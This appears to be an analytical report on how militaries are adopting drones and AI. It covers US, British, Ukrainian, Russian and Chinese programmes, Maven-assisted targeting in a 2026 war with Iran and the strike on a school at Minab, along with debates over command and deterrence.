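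The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would create a similar command under a different name. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the services would take over generating uncrewed forces "sometime in the future", so the senators seem to see a central command partly as a way to get started. The House has no such provision, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about whether the final bill will support the command.

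The American changes stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Change | Stage | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed | Fielded | First used in combat against Iran, in early 2026 |
| Launched Effects, small drones that Army aircraft and vehicles release | Fielded | Nearly 1,500 across 11 divisions and three task forces |
| DAWG budget, 2026 | Funded | $225.9 million |
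| Drone and counter-drone programme, 2027 | Requested | $53.6 billion; committee bills offer a small fraction |
| Army autonomous units in armour, artillery, aviation and supply | Announced | Army order of 1 October; some systems due by fiscal 2028 |
| Robotics career fields | Announced | Guidance due on 4 December |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced | Target date 1 October 2027 |

What has been fielded is much smaller than what was announced, but it arrived quickly. SpektreWorks, which makes the LUCAS drone, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and American forces were firing the drone at Iranian targets less than a year later. Steckler estimates that the company may have as few as 15 employees. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, a senator said that DAWG leads on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats, while the Drone Dominance programme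 concentrates on the smallest drones.

So far the United States has given up little to pay for these changes, because the Pentagon asked for the money on top of a growing budget. The clearest sacrifice came earlier, in February 2024, when the Army cancelled a new crewed scout helicopter and said that the war in Ukraine had changed aerial reconnaissance. The Army is also buying fewer Black Hawk and Apache helicopters, a cut that Senate appropriators support according to Defense Daily, but there is no stated link to drones. Congress often protects old equipment. Steckler cites the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that the Air Force has tried to retire for over a decade over appropriators' objections. If the one-time money never arrives, the services will have to choose between old and new weapons, a choice they have mostly avoided.

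### Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China

Britain's plan is the most explicit about proportions. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a "20-40-40" mix for the British Army. Crewed vehicles and aircraft would make up 20 per cent and control the rest, with 40 per cent reusable uncrewed systems and 40 per cent expendable shells, missiles and one-way attack drones. The mix is an announced target and does not by itself determine how many of each the Army will buy.

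The expendable share is also hard to plan as a proportion. If the percentages referred to numbers of items, a British brigade with 100 crewed vehicles would have 200 reusable machines and 200 expendable ones. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler. If about a hundred brigades shared them equally, each would use 90 a day, and at that rate the British brigade's 200 expendable machines would last little more than two days. How fast factories can replace expendable weapons matters more than how many are in store when a war begins.

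The British review kept a minimum of about 73,000 regular soldiers, so the plan does not reduce headcount. Britain had already decided in 2021 to cut its tank fleet from 227 to 148. It is giving up the idea that crewed vehicles should do most of the killing, and it may give up more if budgets tighten.

Ukraine has adopted drones on a very large scale. In 2024 the government made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military, and drone units also operate throughout the army. Steckler reports that Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month, trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting more. But it relies on drones partly because it is short of infantry, and it has asked its allies for tanks and jets throughout the war. Its example therefore gives other governments little guidance on what they could safely cut.

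Russia created its own branch for uncrewed systems in 2025, after setting up a specialised drone centre called Rubikon. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the director of DAWG argued that a specialised command had let Russia find and strike targets faster and wear down Ukrainian forces in ways that its conventional units could not. He concluded that organising the technology well matters as much as owning it. He was asking Congress to support a similar organisation, but his argument has some weight because Russian units with similar drones had achieved less before the change. Russia has not replaced troops with machines either, and in September 2024 President Vladimir Putin ordered an increase in the active force to 1.5 million.

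China's official aim is an "intelligentised" force. In Chinese military writing, this stage follows mechanisation, which gave the army vehicles, and "informatisation", which connected its units through networks. In the new stage, AI would help to run sensors, command and weapons together. China has reorganised some of its support units, creating an Information Support Force in 2024, and it displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at a parade in September 2025. The parade did not show how many of these machines work or how many units have them. China cut 300,000 troops after 2015, but this was before the present interest in AI and accompanied a shift towards the navy and missile forces.

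China's main advantage may be its factories. Chinese companies make over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones, according to Steckler, and they supply many of the parts in Ukrainian, Russian and American drones. Chinese troops are reportedly also training to defeat an enemy's AI by corrupting its data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. But China last fought a major war in 1979, so it has had less chance than Ukraine or Russia to find out which of its plans don't work.

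None of the five has yet replaced large numbers of tanks, jets or troops with software. They are mostly adding uncrewed machines to the forces they already have. Keeping a large crewed force protects them if the drones perform worse than expected, but it also uses money and attention that new units need.

### Why drones still need pilots

Drones are less autonomous than much of the discussion implies. Steckler found in August 2026 that every uncrewed system in the war in Ukraine still needed at least one human pilot, and many needed a crew. The guidance software that Ukrainian companies sell lets a drone finish an attack only on a target its pilot has already chosen. Groups of drones can share some information, but in January 2026 one company's chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated".

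The limits come partly from size, because a small drone can't carry many sensors or a powerful computer, and both drain its battery. Software that recognises objects performs about 30 per cent worse on portable computers than in the laboratory, according to Steckler. Distinguishing a working tank from a wreck, or a real bunker from a decoy, is also hard, and both armies in Ukraine make decoys. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. More training data would help, but armed forces have no equivalent of the 500,000 hours of driving that the self-driving car company Waymo has recorded on the roads where its cars operate. Even Waymo uses remote human operators for difficult situations.

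Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries their signals. This removes one of the main reasons to adopt autonomy, although each drone still needs its own pilot.

Limited autonomy is still valuable. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate from March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and reports that one Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300. If a drone costs $1,000 without the module and 15 per cent get through, an army needs between six and seven drones for each one that arrives, costing about $6,700. With the module, at 75 per cent, it needs 1.3 drones, costing about $1,700. Each pilot can therefore reach five times as many targets with the same number of flights. The strikes remain imprecise, so the gain in targets destroyed is probably smaller.

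Steckler thinks capable autonomous aircraft that fly with crewed fighters are probably close to achievable, whereas small expendable drones still need significant breakthroughs. Larger aircraft have room for better computers and sensors. The US Army hopes to obtain millions of drones within two or three years, and Steckler expects it may end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones. In that case, the savings on pilots that justify robotic fighters would come first from larger aircraft, while an army that buys a million small drones may need more drone operators than it has now.

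### Eight barriers, in peace and in total war

Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups and uses autonomous drones as the test case. He argues that these barriers are formidable in peacetime and limited wars, but that a total war against a country such as China would lower most of them. The table gives his examples and, for each barrier, what his argument implies for a total war.

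| Barrier | Example | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones lack the power for advanced software | Research speeds up, but some problems remain |
| Cultural inertia | Senior officers made their careers in crewed aircraft | Weakens quickly |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' old contracts | Weakens quickly |
| Political obstacles | Legislators protect jobs in old programmes | Weakens while the public supports the war |
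| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese parts | Money helps, but new factories take time |
| Testing and evaluation | A drone helicopter took six years from first flight to clearance | Shortens, with more risk of failure in combat |
| Integration | Units receive drones without instructions for using them | Remains difficult |
| Human oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Some approvals speed up, but commanders keep their authority |

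Military culture is hard to measure, but its effects are sometimes visible. In 2016, the head of the US Army's aviation centre was asked about buying more uncrewed aircraft and replied, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Ukraine's leaders also resisted small piloted drones at first because the drones looked crude, but they changed their minds when front-line troops needed them to hold territory.

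Slow purchasing procedures can survive repeated reform. An Army history of purchasing reforms between 1960 and 2009 found that successive studies had reached the same conclusions and produced only minor improvements. The current administration has gone further than most, putting single executives in charge of whole categories of weapons and abolishing the formal process for deciding what the military needs. Steckler warns that companies may now be unsure what to build. He also notes that the F-35 fighter, which has had one central office since 2001, still ran more than a decade late, and its costs grew by $250 billion.

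Testing is the barrier Steckler most wants to keep. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told him that if something fails, "we simply stop using it". That is sensible for a $500 drone but not for a missile-defence system or a large autonomous aircraft, where a hidden fault could kill many people before anyone noticed it. The US military rushed the M-16 rifle into service in Vietnam, and Marines found that it jammed in combat. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent. This may speed up deliveries in the short run, but soldiers will not use a system they distrust.

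The industrial barrier would probably be the hardest for the United States to overcome in a war with China. One manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States costs "literally 100 times more" because of limits on Chinese components. Wages add to the gap, since American workers earn about ten times as much as comparable Ukrainian workers. A Ukrainian company working with a British partner won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, which had more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, by more than ten points out of a hundred.

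Other countries might find it harder than Ukraine did to expand production during a war. Ukrainian factories grew while they could still buy cheap Chinese parts, but a war with China would cut off that supply on the first day. Steckler concludes that American factories would need substitutes that do not yet exist in sufficient quantity.

Human oversight limits speed even if everything else works. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The weapons were similar, and the difference came from rules and commanders' judgement. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is loose enough to allow much faster approval. Steckler expects commanders to keep the final decision in the near term, unless a war became so large and fast that they saw no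 alternative.

Steckler bases this on interviews and his own service in Army aviation, and he does not measure how much delay each barrier causes. But some of his examples are of weapons that were fielded quickly. LUCAS reached combat in less than a year during a limited war, and the Army fielded its Launched Effects drones across most of its divisions within about a year. The barriers seem to slow the redesign of forces more than they slow the purchase of simple weapons.

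### Adding drones to old units

A military can buy drones for existing units, or it can start from the task and design a unit around the machines. The Pentagon's checklist for changing how it fights covers doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy. Replicator supplied equipment without new doctrine or organisation. Horowitz has argued that how fast militaries adopt a technology depends on organisational change as well as money.

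The US Army's experience with the Shadow reconnaissance drone shows what can go wrong. In 2006 an aviation brigade in Iraq paired drones from Task Force ODIN with Apache attack helicopters. The task force assigned each aircraft according to the mission and kept upgrading its equipment. According to Steckler, the brigade's commander said missions succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent when the aircraft worked alone. This is one commander's account of his own brigade, so the true gain may have been smaller.

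From 2014 the Army placed Shadow drones in Apache helicopter squadrons to support the Apaches, mainly to fill a gap left by the retirement of an old scout helicopter. The drones took a long time to launch, could not fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle, and added work for pilots who were already busy. Infantry brigades had valued the Shadow as a source of intelligence, but aviation units saw it as a burden, and some left it behind when they deployed. The Army kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler, whose squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing, describes a culture that rewarded officers for reporting success and gave junior leaders few ways to report problems.

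The Shadow's usefulness depended on the unit that owned it, since the drone itself had not changed. A helicopter squadron's schedules, maintenance crews and promotion rules suited helicopters, and the Shadow had to fit them. A unit designed around drones would need large stocks of batteries and people to charge them. Some medium-sized drones in Ukraine take off from catapults that break after about 20 launches, so a unit launching 100 of these drones a day would wear out about five catapults. Signals officers would also have to divide up radio frequencies so that the unit's own jammers did not bring down its drones, which has happened often in Ukraine. An air traffic controller can separate a few helicopters by voice, but could not do the same for hundreds of small aircraft.

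Training may also be too short. The US Army's course for small attack drones lasts three weeks, and Marine Corps courses last two to fifteen days. Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. If they are right, the American courses produce people who can fly a drone but can't yet fight with one. Better software might shorten the training, but troops would still have to learn when to trust it. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

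These tasks take time even when a government is fighting for survival. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and experienced Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024 and took several more months to have much effect, even though the F-16 was a proven aircraft with decades of manuals. A country that waited for a war before building its drone units would probably fight the first year with its old units. If it were losing by then, it might be tempted to make nuclear threats to compensate for the delay.

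The Shadow's history is also relevant to the Autonomous Warfare Command. A separate command could protect drone units from officers who regard them as accessories to helicopters or tanks, and it could avoid the divided purchasing that hurt Replicator. But it could repeat the Army's mistake in another form if specialists in a distant headquarters choose drones that infantry brigades do not want. Ukraine has a separate drone branch but also keeps drone units inside its ordinary brigades, and its pilots can tell manufacturers within days what failed.

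## AI in headquarters and targeting

Software for headquarters has spread faster than autonomous drones, partly because producing more copies doesn't require a factory. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the Pentagon and which puts intelligence, maps and orders on one screen. About 20,000 American personnel used it in mid-2025 (Republic World, *Maven Smart System Explained*), and more than 100,000 did by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves.

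In a January 2026 Pentagon memo, Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). One of the memo's seven priority projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth told officials to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Most of the measures of progress he asked for concern speed and use.

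### One target's path through the software

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), describe what would happen after an Iranian air-defence battery switched on its radar.

The radar signal reaches Maven along with satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data. Maven draws on more than 150 sources (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Recognition software flags a probable battery. A language model then helps staff list targets of a chosen type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. When the war began, this model was Claude, from the American company Anthropic.

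Officers then have to confirm that the object is a battery, that the law permits an attack and that the likely harm to civilians is acceptable. Software can estimate that harm too. A spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Manson that AI screened the data first and people did the verification. RUSI considers the actual degree of human oversight in Iran unclear.

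If officers approve a target, Maven proposes a well-placed unit, a direction of attack and a munition, and a commander selects an option on the screen. After the strike, software reviews the damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes.

Republic World reports that targeting information which once took 12 hours to prepare now arrives in under a minute, and *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool built around agents. Faster software does not shorten the flight to the target, however. In a hypothetical strike, preparation takes 12 hours, review 20 minutes and the flight two hours, for a total of 14 hours and 20 minutes. Cutting preparation to one minute reduces the total to 2 hours and 21 minutes, and making the software ten times faster again would save less than a minute. The remaining delay that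 a headquarters can easily remove is the 20-minute review, so the reviewers come under pressure to hurry.

### What limited the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, described the opening as nearly twice the scale of the attack on Iraq in 2003. Officials later gave totals for the first day, for the first 96 hours (which Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports) and for the first 38 days. Subtracting one from the next gives the pace of the campaign:

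| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First day | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second to fourth day | about 1,000 | about 330 |
| Fifth to 38th day | about 11,000 | about 320 |

The totals are rounded, but after the first day, for which planners had presumably prepared many targets in advance, the pace hardly changed for five weeks. If finding targets had been the limit, the pace should have risen as staffs got used to the software. Aircraft, crews and ammunition seem more likely to have limited it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said afterwards that the war had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The Pentagon is now extending Maven to supply and force readiness.

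By July the campaign was short of targets. Cooper told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources, cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A country has a finite number of targets worth attacking, so an attacker with faster targeting software runs out of them sooner.

Target review need not have been a bottleneck. If one officer spent 20 minutes on each target, the first day would have required about 28 officers on 12-hour shifts, and a later day about nine. At an hour per target, each later day would have required about 27. Their pay would have been very small compared with the cost of the weapons. Yet Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators had exceedingly little time to review the intelligence on each target. Such haste can be justified when the target is a battery that may drive away,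 but not when it is a building.

### The school at Minab

On the first day, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children, while Klare puts the number of dead at over 170. The school had once been part of a military base. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a civilian building, and the school was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

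Accounts differ on how far the software was to blame. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the likely cause. RUSI also blames old data and a lack of diligence, but thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in preparing the strike. Other media reports mention ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

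Even if the officials are right, the software matters because a mistake in an old record can now reach a weapon within minutes, in a list that looks freshly prepared. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* observes that people stayed "in the loop" but nobody compared the old data with the latest satellite images. Software could do much of that comparison. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

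*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise alone does not prove that the software caused the increase, because commanders may also have changed how and where they attacked.

### More strikes without strategic success

Steckler concluded in August that AI had significantly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but that this had neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. Feldstein blames leaders for confusing speed and scale with victory. By late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz.

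Cooper disagrees about the result. He says the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to project power, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Both accounts could be true if the objectives were narrow. The United States also failed to win several earlier wars despite overwhelming firepower and without AI, so the outcome in Iran is weak evidence against the software. It is better evidence that a faster kill chain does not make up for unclear aims.

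The software also had a less noticed benefit, which was faster threat warnings for aircrews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting delivery time from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

### Staffs, command posts and data centres

The largest claimed reduction in staff comes from American exercises in which, according to Republic World, 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had required 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. An exercise is easier than a war, and the 20 presumably relied on other people to collect and label the data. If 20 people, each working a 12-hour shift, had reviewed all the targets of the first day in Iran, they would have had about 14 minutes per target, with no time for other work.

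Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, argue for smaller headquarters on other grounds. They think the American staff system, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too slow and too easy to disrupt. They compared three designs for staffs that use AI and found that small, adaptive teams produced better options faster than large traditional ones. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the work and Strohmeyer works for an AI company, so both had an interest in the result. Jensen and Strohmeyer also want human experts who can check recommendations and take over if the network fails. This limits the savings, because those experts must still learn to do the work without the software.

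In an early example of changed staffing, US Army Cyber Command is creating AI agents for every role in one of its cyber protection teams, and human operators check the agents' work daily, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Army Cyber Command's commander says the agents will strengthen the workforce, not replace it. The most likely change in headquarters generally is that fewer people will compile reports and more will check, correct and maintain the systems that do.

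Smaller staffs would also be easier to hide. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) recounts that an American general called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts". Russia has lost several generals there to precision strikes. An army could therefore split a headquarters into small groups that move often and share one digital picture of the battlefield. But these groups would depend on communications that an enemy can jam, and their radio signals can give away their positions.

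The battlefield picture must be stored in data centres, which an enemy can attack. Maven runs on Amazon's cloud service, according to RUSI. Iran used cheap drones to attack an Amazon data centre during the war, according to *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion. The drones apparently had no AI. Whether or not that centre was running military software, the attack suggests that armed forces will need air defences for sites that used to be purely commercial, and spare capacity in case those sites are damaged. Depending on a few such sites also gives an enemy a reason to hit them early in a war.

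Dependence on suppliers is another weakness. After Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon barred it and turned to OpenAI and other companies, while American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in a war. A model is easier to replace than a bomber fleet, but staff have to learn what mistakes the new one makes.

### Does AI centralise command?

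Senior commanders who can see more of the battlefield may be tempted to make more of the decisions. With a single picture of the fighting, a distant general could choose individual targets and leave no decisions to the officers on the spot. Under mission command, the opposite approach, senior leaders state their aims and the risks they will accept, and local units choose the means. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes mission command as NATO's command philosophy and questions whether all of mission command's principles can apply to machines.

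Burdette and colleagues at RAND expect mission command to survive. According to ScienceBlog's summary, they reject both the idea that a brilliant AI commander would run everything from the centre and the idea that autonomous units would need no centre, because the main limit on command is information rather than brainpower. For example, a platoon knows that the bridge in front of it has collapsed, while headquarters knows that reinforcements are a day away. AI makes both more capable but does not give either one everything the other knows.

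Whether headquarters or a local commander should decide depends on how quickly information travels. Suppose that an enemy battery stays in one place for ten minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/10). If a report takes 20 minutes to reach headquarters and come back as an order, the chance is about 14 per cent, and a local commander should decide. If software cuts the delay to two minutes, the chance is 82 per cent and central control becomes workable. Jamming would immediately make local command the better choice again. So AI probably strengthens the case for centralisation where communications are good, as they largely were for American forces over Iran, and RAND's conclusion fits best in a war against an opponent who can cut the links.

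AI could also shift control without changing the formal chain of command. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, point out that software filters the options that reach a commander. If a system designed elsewhere discards one of four options, a local officer has less freedom, even with full authority to choose among the remaining three.

In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) found that some Chinese military researchers want to delegate decisions to lower levels, an approach called mission command, because they expect future wars to overwhelm commanders with data. This conflicts with the Communist Party's preference for tight political control. The RAND team describes three possible futures. China might adopt mission command fully and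 become faster and harder to paralyse, which could make its leaders more willing to use force. It might keep central control and remain slow. Or it might adopt mission command unevenly, with some units exceeding their authority while senior commanders bypass the levels below them, a practice called "skip-echelon command". The team worries most about uneven adoption in a crisis, because Beijing might not fully control its front line.

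AI might let the Chinese Communist Party speed up military decisions without delegating them. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) reviews more than 100 Chinese articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. In one, officers from an air-defence brigade propose an "order-dispatch" system that would send out a real-time target list and use software to assign each target to a suitable weapon, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers. The system would take the choice of weapon from local officers without giving headquarters more work. Wang and colleagues think China may also use AI to make up for weaknesses in its commanders. However, journal articles are a poor guide to what units do, and the ones reviewed pay little attention to the risk of escalation.

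### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay gave the best-known argument that AI will make people more important in war. In Georgia Tech's account, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether an object is a missile launcher, and judgement means deciding how much each possible result matters. When the price of one input falls, the inputs used with it become more valuable, as cheap flights increase the demand for hotels. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that machine learning raises the value of good data and clear judgement, both of which are often missing in war.

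Let p be the probability that a building is a launcher site, B the benefit of destroying a launcher and C the harm of hitting civilians by mistake. An attack is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, a rule of the same form as Schelling's for striking first. The software supplies p, but people have to supply B and C. Suppose p is 0.95 and B is 10. Each attack then has an expected value of +5 if C is 90, and −15 if C is 490. If an officer wrongly sets C at 90 instead of 490, attacking 10 targets does an expected 150 units of net harm. If the software lets the officer attack 1,000 targets, the same error does 15,000.

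The war in Iran supports much of the argument. Bad data seems to have led to the strike at Minab, and the shortage of worthwhile targets by July was a problem with the war's aims. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Lindsay classes Claude and Maven as decision support, which is only as good as the organisation that uses it. He adds that seeing farther and striking faster increase the amount of information a military has to process.

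But the 2022 argument was about statistical prediction, and newer systems do more than predict. Maven can rank targets by strategic importance and suggest courses of action, tasks that used to fall under human judgement. Wang and colleagues thought the language models of late 2025 were too brittle for many tactical decisions because they lacked a reliable understanding of how the world works. Models have improved a lot since then, so an argument based on their lack of skill could soon be out of date.

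The argument that AI makes human judgement more valuable is stronger if judgement means authority over aims. A better model might estimate the effects of bombing a power station more accurately than any staff officer, but it could not settle whether those effects are worth the deaths, because that depends on what a government wants and will answer for. Even if judgement becomes more valuable, armed forces may not exercise more of it. Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) calls for systems that expose uncertainty and encourage questions, whereas the Pentagon's strategy rewards short cycles and wide use.

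Some of the judgement also now happens earlier. When software ranks 1,000 targets, whoever chose the ranking criteria has already made part of each decision. That person may be an intelligence officer typing a request or a company engineer who has never met the commander.

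## Stationing and sending machines instead of troops

Troops, like headquarters, have to spread out. On the Ukrainian front, soldiers often hold positions in twos and threes, several hundred metres apart, while drones watch the gaps and attack anyone who crosses them. Vehicles rarely survive long within about 15 kilometres of the line, so infantry walk the rest of the way, and ground robots or heavy drones carry much of their food and ammunition.

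A thinly manned front line exposes fewer soldiers, but infantry can slip through it. In August 2025 small groups of Russian soldiers walked through gaps near Dobropillia, in eastern Ukraine, and got about ten kilometres behind the front before Ukrainian reserves stopped them. Fog and jamming hamper drones, and drones can't clear cellars. An army that relies on drones to cover its front therefore still needs troops behind the line who can counter-attack. Ukraine was also short of infantry, so it is hard to tell how much drones alone would have thinned its line.

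Behind the front, the main argument for dispersal is that it forces an enemy to use more missiles. An enemy might disable a battalion of 600 soldiers with one missile if they all sleep in the same barracks, but would need 60 hits if they are split into 60 groups of ten. The US Air Force has a similar plan, called Agile Combat Employment, to spread its aircraft among many small airfields. But each site needs fuel, guards, repair crews and air defences. Uncrewed aircraft reduce what each site needs, since they have no pilots to house and some can take off without a runway.

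Distance protects large bases less than it used to. In June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukrainian agents hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked several airfields that housed bombers, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes the operation as an example of AI-assisted coordination of small drones going from prototype to combat within a single campaign.

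### Uncrewed forces around Taiwan

The best-known plan for stationing machines ahead of troops concerns Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, said he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands of uncrewed vessels and aircraft if China invaded, to delay the invasion until crewed forces arrived. According to the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, the defence needs weapons that are cheap enough to lose and fully autonomous, because jamming would make it impossible to communicate with them.

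*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, used a wargame to examine long-range uncrewed submarines in a Taiwan conflict. The submarines showed promise for surveillance before the fighting, for dealing with mines and for attacking in swarms at chokepoints, but they were vulnerable in the shallow, narrow Taiwan Strait. Garlauskas concluded that they would not be decisive, and would be useful only if the United States deployed large numbers, planned in advance and integrated them with other American and allied forces.

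Advance planning matters because small uncrewed submarines are slow. At three knots, one would need about three weeks to travel the 2,750 kilometres from Guam to Taiwan, whereas an aircraft carrier at 30 knots would take about two days. If the submarine could stay at sea for 60 days, it would spend about 40 of them travelling and 20 near Taiwan, so the navy would need three submarines to keep one there. From a port two days away, one submarine could stay on patrol for 56 of the 60 days. Machines may therefore reduce the need for large bases, but they increase the need for nearby ones, which are easier for China to attack.

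Uncrewed weapons in storage also give a rival less to observe. Moving a division of troops takes weeks and is visible to satellites, which alarms the rival but gives it warning. A commander could launch drones from shipping containers within hours, and those containers look like any others. A rival that can't tell whether an attack is coming may keep its own forces at higher readiness all the time. This is an inference from how the weapons work, and no study has measured the effect.

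These changes in posture affect deterrence in three conflicting ways. Governments may use force more readily when their own people are safe. A rival may take machines less seriously than troops. And a government that loses a machine can more easily decide not to retaliate.

### Force becomes cheaper to use

The United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan after 2004, but it would hardly have sent pilots there so often. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it look less risky to the government that uses them. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites experiments in which American national security officials and the American public were more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. An MQ-1 Predator drone costs about $4 million and a comparable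 crewed aircraft, the MC-12, about $17 million, but leaders care more about the crew's lives than about the difference in price.

Lin-Greenberg describes Mahnken, Sharp and Kim's argument that frequent drone patrols deter aggression because they detect preparations early and make surprise harder. He also cites Lyall, who expects cheap drones to tempt states to reopen frozen conflicts. Both effects could occur, since a drone used to watch a border can also be used to attack across it.

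In a Boston University talk summarised in the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg expected clashes to become more frequent but generally less intense. Whether that makes war more or less likely depends on how much more often clashes happen and how much less likely each one is to lead to war, and nobody knows either number. If a clash between drones is a fifth as likely to lead to war as a clash between crewed aircraft, the total risk rises only if clashes become more than five times as common.

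### Troops as a tripwire

During the Cold War, the American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack. Its purpose was to ensure that an attack would kill Americans, making it hard for a president to stay out of the war. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. American troops in South Korea and NATO's battlegroups in the Baltic states partly serve the same purpose.

The argument can be put in the same form as the earlier ones. Suppose an attacker gains G if its victim's ally stays out of the war and loses C if the ally fights, and let q be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the ally fights. Attacking is worthwhile if

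(1 − q) × G > q × C.

If G is 20 and C is 80, the attacker expects to gain from attacking whenever q is below 0.2. If q is 0.5 with the ally's troops in place, the attacker expects to lose 30. If the ally withdraws the troops, leaves only drones and q falls to 0.1, the attacker expects to gain 10.

The drones could make up the difference by sinking enough ships to cost the attacker more than 10, but only if someone orders them to fight. If the ally controls them and uses them only if it goes to war, the damage they do is part of C, which the attacker multiplies by the same 0.1. C would then have to rise from 80 to more than 180. Drones that belong to the country under attack are a better deterrent, because that country will almost certainly use them.

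The value of a tripwire is open to dispute, because troop deaths do not bind a government to fight, especially if it sees little at stake. After a bombing in Beirut killed 241 American service members in 1983, the United States withdrew from Lebanon within months.

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues explored the question in a RAND wargame, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons (Wong, *The Serious Side of Gaming*, RAND, 2020).

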